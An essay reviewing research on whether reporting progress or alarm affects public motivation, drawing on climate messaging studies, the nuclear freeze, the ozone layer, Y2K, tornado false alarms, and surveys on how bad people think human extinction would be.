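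An advocate deciding whether to announce a success or say nothing needs to know how motivated people are after reading a neutral message. Suppose they score 5.0 out of 7. If readers of a pessimistic message score 5.4 and readers of an optimistic one score 5.2, announcing the success is better than silence, although an alarming message would be better still. If those scores are 5.0 and 4.8, silence is better than announcing the success. The gap between the pessimistic and optimistic messages is 0.2 in both cases, so the advocate can't decide from that gap alone.

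### Two opposing effects

News of progress can change two beliefs at once, and a simple formula shows how they interact:

motivation = danger remaining × difference one's own effort makes

Suppose someone puts the danger at 0.40 and thinks that joining a campaign would remove a fraction 0.20 of it, which is far more than one person could manage. Her motivation is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. Good news then lowers her estimate of the danger to 0.30. Her new motivation depends on whether the news also changes her view of the campaign.

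| What she concludes | Danger remaining | Difference her effort makes | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The danger is smaller, and joining is no more useful | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The danger is smaller, and joining is somewhat more useful | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| The danger is smaller, and joining is much more useful | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

If she thinks the danger has fallen by a quarter, her belief in the campaign has to rise by a third to keep her motivation the same. If she thinks the danger has halved, her belief has to double. The people who read Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message saw less risk and felt no more able to help, so they resemble the case in which motivation falls to 0.06.

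Telling people that action works can also fail to make them do more. In an online experiment with 161 people, short videos about individual or collective action strengthened the belief that such action works, but did not make people more committed to acting. The videos may have made action seem less urgent. In Witte's model, people need to see a serious threat as well as a remedy before they act.

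Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *Good news about good news?*, explain why the same news could lead one person to join a campaign and another to leave. Suppose success is worth £1,000 to someone and taking part costs her £5 worth of time. On a strict calculation, she should join if her effort raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. Good news might persuade someone who thought the cause hopeless that her effort could now make the difference, but it might also persuade an existing member that the campaign will win without her.

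In a movement of millions, one person's effort barely affects the outcome, so people who join must have other reasons. Chiancone and colleagues give the examples of a conformist, who finds it easier to join when many others have, and a team player, who enjoys a success more if she contributed to it. News that a cause is winning should attract both, though it might repel a contrarian.

### A larger test

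Chiancone and colleagues questioned Hornsey and Fielding's method. People who read a text about emissions and then answer questions about climate change can guess what the researchers expect, and some may answer accordingly. This is more likely when researchers ask people how a message affected them, as Hornsey and Fielding did.

Chiancone and colleagues therefore gave 2,001 Americans a quiz on climate facts in May 2023. Of these, 73% were too pessimistic about the trend in American emissions, and 92% underestimated how far the cost of solar power had fallen. The researchers then told each person the right answers to between zero and three questions, chosen at random from those two and a third about jobs in solar and wind power. They presented the answers as surprising facts from the quiz.

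The good news had no detectable average effect on any of six outcomes:

- confidence that the world will halve its emissions by 2050
- worry about climate change
- belief that people can do something about it
- willingness to pay higher taxes for climate policy
- support for stronger policy
- donations to a climate group from a possible $100 lottery prize.

The study had a 50% to 95% chance, depending on the outcome, of detecting a change as small as 0.05 standard deviations for each piece of news. It would therefore almost certainly have detected a large loss of support.

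One result does point towards complacency. Among the people who had been most pessimistic in the quiz, each piece of good news reduced the intended donation by about $3.42. Three pieces would reduce it by about $10, compared with an average donation of $21.94 across the whole sample. The result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the test is worth repeating because the news was newest to these people.

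The good news did not make people more confident that the world would halve its emissions, and it may have changed neither belief in the formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence that advocates do little harm by telling people a few true facts about progress, for example in a press release. It is much weaker evidence about how people respond when years of good news convince them that the danger is passing. The participants also included about three times as many Democrats as Republicans, and American opinions on climate change are unusually fixed.

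*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, a 2025 study that followed people over a longer period, reports that they changed their beliefs more after good climate news than after bad, at least in the larger of its samples. This is the reverse of what researchers found for claims about health hazards, but it fits the optimism about the future that Baumeister and colleagues noticed. Those who leaned most towards the good news later did less for the environment. The study did not assign this tendency, so these people may have differed from others in other ways too, including how much they wanted an excuse to do nothing.

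### Progress towards a goal

Psychologists who study personal goals have found a similar kind of relaxation. *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (Fishbach and Dhar, 2005) reports four studies of whether people who feel they have made progress towards a goal then act against it. In one, dieters marked on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. Some had a scale that ran to 25 pounds either side of the ideal, which made their gap look small, while for others it ran to only five. The dieters then chose an apple or a chocolate bar as a gift. Of those given the wider scale, 85% took the chocolate, compared with 58% of the others. Just planning to make progress later could also lead people to choose against their goal.

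These dieters were working towards their own goal and felt they had earned a rest. Someone who hears that malaria deaths have fallen has usually done nothing to reduce them, so she has not earned a rest, but she may still feel that somebody is dealing with the problem.

A person's level of commitment also seems to matter. In 2008 Minjung Koo and Ayelet Fishbach reported an experiment with a charity raising money for African children orphaned by AIDS. The charity had reached half of its target. Some letters stressed the half it had raised, and others the half it still needed. Regular donors responded better to letters about the money still needed, while people who had not given before responded better to letters about the money already raised.

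Koo and Fishbach explain this by the questions people ask themselves. People who are not yet committed to a cause wonder whether it is worth joining, and they take progress as a sign that it is. Once committed, they wonder where effort is needed, and look at what remains to be done. On this account, a campaign should use its successes to recruit new people and remind its members of the work left to do. David Wohl's letter begging AIDS activists not to relax fits this advice, since its readers were already committed.

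This conflicts with the view of the organisers who value wins mainly for keeping existing members. Both may be right, since Koo and Fishbach measured a single donation, while organisers care whether people still come to meetings a year later. A member could give more this month because the group is short of its goal, and still leave next year if it never gets there.

A fundraising target also differs from a danger. When a charity has raised £10,000 of the £100,000 it needs, a gift of £100 covers about 0.1% of the remaining gap. When it has raised £90,000, the same gift covers 1%. Progress makes each gift look more useful, and the target remains just as important. When a danger shrinks, a contribution may not look any more useful, and there is less reason to make it.

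### Obama's election and HIV treatment

Barack Obama's election in November 2008 allowed researchers to study the effects of a widely known success. Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2009) surveyed American students before and after it. After the election, the students thought racism was less of a problem, believed more firmly that anyone can succeed through hard work, and saw less need for further progress towards racial equality. They also gave less support to policies to reduce racial inequality, such as affirmative action.

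This is the clearest example of what people who argue against reporting progress fear, because Obama's election did not directly change schools, wages or policing. It also casts doubt on the idea that progress is safe to report whenever people can see who achieved it. The students knew that millions of voters and volunteers had elected Obama, yet they seem to have concluded that the work was nearly complete.

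The study has no comparison group, because nobody could keep some students from hearing who had won. The financial crisis, which was worsening at the same time, could have reduced support for spending on any policy. The sample was also small, and because the students answered soon after a historic result, the study does not show how long the change lasted.

Effective treatment for HIV, which became available in the mid-1990s, raised a similar fear that people would stop protecting themselves. In 2004, Nicole Crepaz and two colleagues combined 25 studies to test this. People with HIV who were receiving the treatment were no more likely to have unprotected sex than those who were not. People whose treatment had reduced the virus to undetectable levels were also no more likely to do so than those whose virus was still detectable.

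However, people who believed that treatment prevents transmission, or who worried less about unsafe sex because treatment existed, had about 80% higher odds of having unprotected sex. Some may have become less careful because of the good news. Others may already have been taking risks and found in the news a reason not to worry.

Later research established that people whose treatment keeps HIV undetectable do not pass it on through sex, so couples who stopped using condoms for that reason were responding correctly to a lower risk. The studies measured only private precautions, so they cannot show whether activists stopped campaigning once the drugs worked, as Wohl believed.

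### Constructive and false hope

The kind of hope that good news encourages may matter more than the amount. In the survey that Katarina Zimmer described in Undark, some hopeful and some doubtful Americans were unusually willing to act. The survey distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. Constructive hope means expecting people to deal with the problem, and constructive doubt means worrying that they will not do enough. False hope means believing that something other than human effort will solve it, and fatalistic doubt means believing that nobody can.

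The table shows how strongly each belief was associated with intentions to take political action, such as writing to officials, and with support for climate policies among 1,310 people. A figure of +0.17 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the belief scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other three beliefs held constant.

| Belief | Example | Political action | Policy support |
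|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| False hope | Nature, or science and technology, will solve it | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.29 | −0.25 |

Constructive hope was more strongly linked to political intentions among people who also had more constructive doubt. The formula would predict this, because people who expect others to help but fear that this help will not be enough have reason to think both that the danger remains and that their own effort counts.

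The survey dates from 2013, and activism may create constructive hope, since activists spend time with people who are trying. But the difference between the two kinds of hope helps to explain why experiments on hopeful messages have had conflicting results. *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* summarises earlier studies in which such messages made people more willing to act, had no effect, lowered their sense of risk or even made them angry.

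News of scientific progress seems particularly likely to encourage false hope. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* describes experiments in which some people read about scientific progress and others read an article that cast doubt on it. Those who read about progress had weaker environmental attitudes and intentions, and were more willing to agree that sorting waste is unnecessary. Students who read about progress also spent less on air filters for a factory in a hypothetical decision.

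Both articles were slanted, so the difference may come partly from the doubtful article making people more careful, as with Hornsey and Fielding's gap. Still, people who hear that a technology will solve a problem are led to think that somebody else is doing the work, and promises that AI will cut emissions could have the same effect.

### Progress made and effort under way

A report can describe progress already made, such as "Emissions from power stations have fallen by a third", or effort under way, such as "Forty councils are replacing their gas boilers, and yours votes next month". The second message gives no reason to think the danger has gone, and it may make joining in seem more normal and more useful.

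Surveys give some support to this distinction. When researchers asked Americans who believed in global warming what made them hopeful that people could reduce it, 16% mentioned people's efforts and 15% growing awareness, against 10% for science and technology. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, published this year, people often said they took hope from seeing others begin to care and change their habits. But these answers don't show whether hopeful people go on to act.

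Other people's efforts can also be an excuse to do less. People who hear that scientists or ministers are dealing with a problem may think their own help isn't needed, while people who hear that their neighbours are dealing with it may think they ought to help. If so, reports of ongoing effort should work best when those making it resemble the audience and still need help. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

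The most successful message in Goldwert and colleagues' study combined the two kinds of report by presenting the methods behind the Sunrise Movement's past success as something people could still use. But the message also promised happiness, so the study cannot show how much the success story contributed. Goldwert and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the fossil fuel projects that met social resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed. That figure would suit such a message well because it shows that opposition can work, though most projects survive it.

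Another experiment found that success stories encourage action, but its evidence is much weaker. MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, gave 140 North Americans one of two invented articles. The optimistic one reported, for example, that conservation was saving many endangered species, and the pessimistic one said that the time for action had passed. Readers of the optimistic article felt 0.42 points more optimistic on a five-point scale, and more optimistic people were more likely to donate their study pay to the World Wildlife Fund.

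Only 17 people made that donation. The researchers estimated that the rise in optimism increased the chance of donating by about two percentage points. The comparison also favoured hope, because the gloomy article was alarming and also told readers that nothing could be done. MacKinnon and colleagues had no neutral group either.

Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals* describes an experiment that separated those two kinds of gloom by giving climate messages different endings. One ending was optimistic, one was pessimistic but left room for a good outcome, and one said it was too late. The pessimistic ending aroused more emotion than the optimistic one, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they believed their own actions could influence climate change. This agrees with Hornsey and Fielding, whose optimistic message did not increase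 efficacy, and gives communicators little reason to add a cheerful last paragraph.

Young people disagree about which effect is stronger. Researchers interviewed young people with and without symptoms of depression for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health*. One said that people who hear a hopeful message would "probably feel less inclined to make changes themselves". Another was tired of making an effort and hearing only bad news, and asked, "So why do I keep trying?" The first, who preferred messages that use fear, had symptoms of depression and the second, who wanted good news, did not, although some in both groups favoured a balance.

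The speaker who asked why they should keep trying was already making an effort and wanted to see a result. Organisers argue for celebrating wins on the same grounds. An experiment that followed such people for a year would test their claim better than any of these studies has. Researchers could send some volunteers regular news of what their campaign had achieved, others news of what remained to be done, and the rest only the date of the next meeting, then count how many in each group turned up.

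## What happened to public concern after past alarms

Experiments on alarming messages and good news last minutes, or two weeks at most with follow-up, but campaigns last years. Past alarms are messier evidence, but they show what the public and policymakers did over a longer time. The American nuclear freeze movement declined while the weapons were still in place. Governments went on protecting the ozone layer long after it had left the headlines. The Year 2000 computer problem caused so little disruption that many people decided it had never existed.

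### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking America to stop alone, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would support asking both sides to stop. The first test of her prediction came in November 1980 in western Massachusetts, where 59 of the 62 towns that voted on a freeze approved it, according to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

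Ronald Reagan won the presidency in the same month after promising to spend more on the military, and members of his administration talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. The movement then grew fast. The International Disarmament Institute estimates that between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. The campaign collected more than 2.3 million signatures, about one for every hundred Americans. That year the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

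Alarm probably did not create public support for a nuclear freeze. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as the year before. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, put support for a mutual freeze at 77%, and reported that it had held firm since 1945. Forsberg's proposal and the freeze ballots gave people who already agreed a simple way to act on their view.

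Fiske wrote that when it came to nuclear war, most Americans "do nothing." People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most Americans expected to die if one happened, yet they seldom worried about it. Fiske compared them to a friend with cancer who had the same odds of dying and went on with her normal life. Fiske found no evidence that people expected their own actions to make a difference.

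### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched ABC's *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had warned in the Sunday magazine *Parade* that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compares opinion polls from before and after the autumn of 1983. In June, 51% of Americans said they worried a lot about nuclear war. This rose to 59% in late September, after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, and was 60% in early December, after the television film *The Day After*. Almost all of the rise therefore came before the broadcast. Powell also found that the share who thought a nuclear war likely had peaked in 1982 at about 40%, though this figure is an average of questions with different wordings.

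The salience of nuclear war may have changed more than people's worry about it. In a poll on 8 December, 18% of respondents named something related to nuclear war as the country's main problem, twice the average for the year, but 52% named the economy.

Researchers disagreed about the effect of the film *The Day After*. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast and found little of the shift in attitudes that many people had expected. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help to prevent one, and concluded that the film had affected people more than reports of the polls suggested. Both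 findings could be right, because a film can make people think more about nuclear war without changing their views on policy, and most Americans already favoured a nuclear freeze.

The film also didn't suggest anything viewers could do. Sagan did include a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, but Powell points out how small this remedy was beside the catastrophe Sagan had described. In Witte's model, people in that position try to control their fear instead of the danger. In polls from 1981 and 1982, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, which fits the model.

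A study of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984, which Powell describes, shows why the kind of alarm people feel matters. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from despair, meaning the belief that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less so. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so students who worried more were no more likely to despair.

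The film did affect Reagan, who had the power to act. He saw it before the public did and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

### Why the freeze movement faded

The Nation's *Remembering June 12* suggests that the antinuclear movement lost strength partly because it had succeeded. It reports that support for more military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985. Advocates who fear complacency would say that the public relaxed as the danger receded. Part of the fall may also have happened simply because Congress had already increased the military budget, so fewer people thought it needed more.

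Complacency does not explain the decline well, because most of the decline came before the progress on arms control. According to Wittner, media coverage dropped quickly after 1983. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that year, but the Senate defeated one. Reagan won a second term by a landslide in November 1984, although his opponent's party had endorsed the freeze. The first treaty of the period to remove a whole class of nuclear missiles was not signed until December 1987. The campaign had shrunk by then, and it merged with an older peace group that year.

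People also stopped campaigning well before they stopped worrying. In November 1985, nearly eight in ten Americans still told pollsters they were at least a little worried about the possibility of nuclear war. Expectations of war fell later. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. That decline fits the thaw in relations with the Soviet Union, but it came too late to explain why the movement had lost momentum by 1985.

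Reassurance may have had some effect earlier. In April 1982 Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and arms talks opened that summer. In 1983 he proposed a missile shield in space, which offered worried people a different solution. The polls don't show how much of the decline in concern came from these moves and how much from boredom, defeat and the movement's internal problems. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict much the same decline without any good news.

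Membership figures are patchy, but in 1984, after the nuclear freeze movement's peak, a political committee called Freeze Voter still had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, according to Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015). These volunteers had not become complacent, but they lost the election they had worked on, and many supporters had no obvious next step.

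Policymakers responded more strongly than the public did, and at first they resisted the nuclear freeze campaign. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials who made public appearances against the freeze. Reagan claimed without evidence that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. But in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. By the early 1990s the United States and Russia had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals.

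Wittner credits the movement and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who said peace groups had influenced his thinking. Other historians think Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. If Wittner is even partly right, the movement had its greatest effect on policy after its mass protests had ended.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Many Americans gave up spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most aerosols that contained CFCs. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its forecast to 2% to 4%. The Reagan administration shelved plans for further limits, and world production of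 CFCs, which had fallen, began to rise again.

Reassuring news weakened action on ozone loss. Scientists said the danger had been small all along, which gave policymakers who believed them a good reason to do less. But the forecasts were wrong. In May 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss no model had predicted.

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Every country eventually joined. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls, and the scientists who advise its members expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

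The ozone layer's recovery can be used to test whether announcing progress weakens the effort behind it. In September 2014 the UN reported that the ozone layer was on track to recover by the middle of the century, and newspapers around the world covered the report. In June 2016 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon reported the first clear signs that the Antarctic hole was healing. If progress reports make governments relax, support for the Montreal Protocol should have weakened after these announcements.

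Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol in October 2016 by agreeing to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many CFCs. These gases do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The US Senate seldom approves environmental treaties, but in 2022 it approved this amendment by 69 votes to 27.

The one serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, where some factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The rise began before the good news was announced in 2014, and the factories probably used CFC-11 because it was cheap. The report led China to inspect factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

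The Montreal Protocol did not depend on continued public alarm. It had binding deadlines, trade restrictions on countries that stayed out and a fund to help poorer members, and only a few companies made CFCs, several of which could sell the substitutes. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same question about the ozone layer over a long period, so nobody can say how quickly concern faded, if it did, but countries kept complying. Climate campaigners cannot count on the same result, because fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs had.

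### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had saved memory for decades by storing years as two digits, so that 1999 was "99". Many computers would read "00" as 1900 and then miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. During the 1990s engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail on 1 January 2000. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs usually start at about $300 billion. Only minor faults occurred on the day, and commentators soon called the alarm a hoax or a racket for consultants.

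The millennium bug was a real fault. In the mid-1990s a grocery shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Some errors remained after the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is less clear whether the faults would have caused a disaster if left unrepaired.

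Successful prevention makes the warning look exaggerated, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. A day without problems would look the same whether the danger had been invented or the repairs had worked.

A quiet New Year was only weak evidence that the danger had been invented. Suppose someone thinks there was a 50% chance that the fault would have caused serious disruption if everyone had ignored it. Suppose also that, in a country that made thorough repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year was 90% if the danger was real and 100% if it was invented. The quiet New Year should then lower that person's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

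People would learn much more from a quiet New Year in a country that did nothing. Suppose the chance of a quiet day there was only 30% if the danger was real. Their estimate of the chance that the danger was real should then fall to 23%.

The economist John Quiggin and other critics looked at places that had done less to prepare for the year 2000 computer bug. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent comparatively little, and many small firms and American schools did hardly anything. None of them suffered serious disruption, though the US State Department had worried enough about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to offer embassy staff a chance to leave before the New Year. The lack of disruption is good evidence that the richest countries bought more protection than they needed, particularly for minor systems that they could have repaired after a failure.

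The lack of serious year 2000 computer failures in countries that started repairs late is weaker evidence than it seems that the repairs achieved nothing. These countries could use corrected software from American companies and copy methods that others had tested at great expense. Many also depended less on computers, and some may have reported fewer of their failures. Suppose there was a 50% chance that repairs were needed, and that a quiet day was certain if they weren't. If a country that needed repairs had only a 30% chance of a quiet day, a quiet day would lower the 50% estimate to 23%. If borrowed repairs raised that chance to 70%, the estimate would fall only to 41%. The comparison therefore supports a middle view, that the most important repairs prevented real harm and that a large part of the rest was waste.

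Fixing the Year 2000 problem did not require a mass movement, because the people who had to act were managers with budgets. Governments got their attention by requiring public companies to report on their readiness. Engineers kept working to a fixed deadline despite good news and falling public concern. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expected major problems fell from about a third at the end of 1998 to fewer than one in ten a year later. In early 2000 a US Senate committee concluded that the work had averted a crisis, but some people still believed the problem had been a hoax.

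Failing to report progress makes the preparedness paradox worse, because people who never hear what the repairs found can judge the danger only by the fact that nothing went wrong. Ozone scientists avoided much of this problem. They published measurements of the banned gases as they declined, and in 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty that banned them, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. An organisation that repairs its computers could similarly keep a public list of the failures it found in testing.

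### Repeated false alarms

People who doubt that the repairs mattered see the Year 2000 problem as a false alarm. In the nuclear plant experiments, people forgave managers for a single false alarm that the managers were open about, but in Aesop's fable the villagers stop coming after several. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good place to look for the effect of repeated false alarms, because about three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms and the National Weather Service records every one.

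*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. The comparison does not show why casualties were higher. People may have ignored warnings, or areas with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure.

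Surveys of people's behaviour give conflicting answers. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people soon after severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. By their estimate, if 70% of people would act in a county where 60% of warnings were false, about 61% would act where 80% were. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents said there were few or no false alarms in their area, and people's beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. If the effect is real, people may respond to experience that they can't put into numbers.

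Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. But their sample was not well suited to finding an effect, because few counties had reliable warnings to compare against. On average, about 87% of warnings in these counties were false, and for some 30% of respondents the figure was 100%.

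Trust is a likely link between false alarms and inaction. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey and found that people who thought the warning system made more errors (false alarms or missed tornadoes) had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.

An experiment can rule out differences between places as an explanation. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 students to decide whether to salt roads on 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised some students to salt whenever the chance of frost reached 10%, and others when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. The smoke-detector rule gives 20% as the best threshold, since $1,000 is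 20% of $5,000. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results. In the table, trust runs from 1 to 6. Compliance compares the choices of students who received advice with those of students who received none, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Advice to salt at | Nights with advice | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust | Compliance |
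|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% produced nine more false alarms and reduced trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and compliance by about 0.5. Raising it from 20% to 30% gained almost nothing. At 40%, students trusted the advice but stopped following it, perhaps because it missed most of the freezing nights. LeClerc and Joslyn presented the experiment as evidence for a false-alarm effect, since the extra false alarms did some harm. Lim and colleagues could cite it as evidence against one, since reducing false alarms below the number at the 20% threshold did no good.

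Students who saw the probability of frost alongside the advice made better decisions than those who saw only the advice, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and trusted the forecasts slightly more. A warning that gives a 30% chance of frost is not wrong when the night stays mild. Advocates have the same protection if they state the probability of a disaster instead of saying that it will happen. However, the students were risking imaginary money, and a family deciding whether to shelter from a tornado may not weigh a probability so calmly.

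People who still believe a warning may also refuse to act on it because they are tired. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of how people respond to pandemics and disasters, notes that evacuation is exhausting, so people who have fled several times for nothing may be unable to face doing it again. However, LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would leave the next time.

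In Carnation, Washington, where sirens warn of dam failure, a resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms she would wait to find out whether the next one was real, a delay that could kill her if the dam had failed.

Forecasters have changed how they issue tornado warnings because of this research and their own worries. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which means fewer false alarms but more missed storms and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties by about the same amount, so trading one for the other should save few lives. Better forecasts would reduce false alarms and also give people more notice.

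Officials who deal with volcanoes tend to make the opposite choice, since one missed eruption can kill thousands. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts a 1970s evacuation in the Caribbean, which experts later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to evacuate people below Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. The volcano's 1985 eruption killed more than 20,000 people.

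Tornado warnings prove right or wrong within an hour, so people can learn how far to trust them. A warning about nuclear war or the climate in 2100 may not prove right or wrong in a lifetime. This protects the person who gives it from being proved wrong, but supporters get no feedback, and some may get bored and leave long before anyone knows whether the warning was right.

Fear of raising a false alarm can also stop people from warning others. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 people that participants were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large disasters because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources. If the public forgives a first false alarm as readily as the nuclear plant experiments suggest, some of these people are keeping quiet about real dangers to avoid blame they would not receive.

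## Warnings and good news about AI

Some people who work on artificial intelligence warn that it could cause human extinction, and others say that researchers are making progress in preventing this. The public's response to both messages depends partly on how bad people think extinction would be and how high they rank it among other problems.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then tested whether people think extinction is far worse than other huge catastrophes, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone.

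Most people rank no catastrophe above one that kills 80% of humanity, and rank that above one that kills everyone, but this ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. In a world of eight billion people, the catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths should think that going from no catastrophe to 80% is the bigger loss. But the survivors of a partial catastrophe could rebuild, while extinction also prevents all later generations from living. Parfit therefore thought that going from 80% to everyone was the bigger loss.

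Schubert and colleagues randomly gave 1,251 British people and 855 Americans one of five versions of the thought experiment. The table shows how many agreed with Parfit, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The victims become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
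| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the standard version of the study, fewer than a quarter of people thought extinction was uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest this is because people focus on the victims and neglect the future. Psychic numbing, in which feeling doesn't keep up with the number of victims, can't be the whole explanation, because a reminder about the future changed many answers without changing the number of deaths.

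In the experiment, describing a wonderful future did the most to make extinction seem worse. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (correlation 0.51). An advocate who describes only the danger therefore leaves out much of what makes extinction different from other disasters. However, the experiment described a future without wars, crime or sadness, which no honest advocate can promise, and it measured moral judgements rather than willingness to act.

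People may think extinction would be terrible and still rank it below everyday problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the priority people gave extinction depended on the question. When they asked 185 Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. A third group, asked to divide limited resources between extinction risk and everyday issues, leaned slightly towards extinction.

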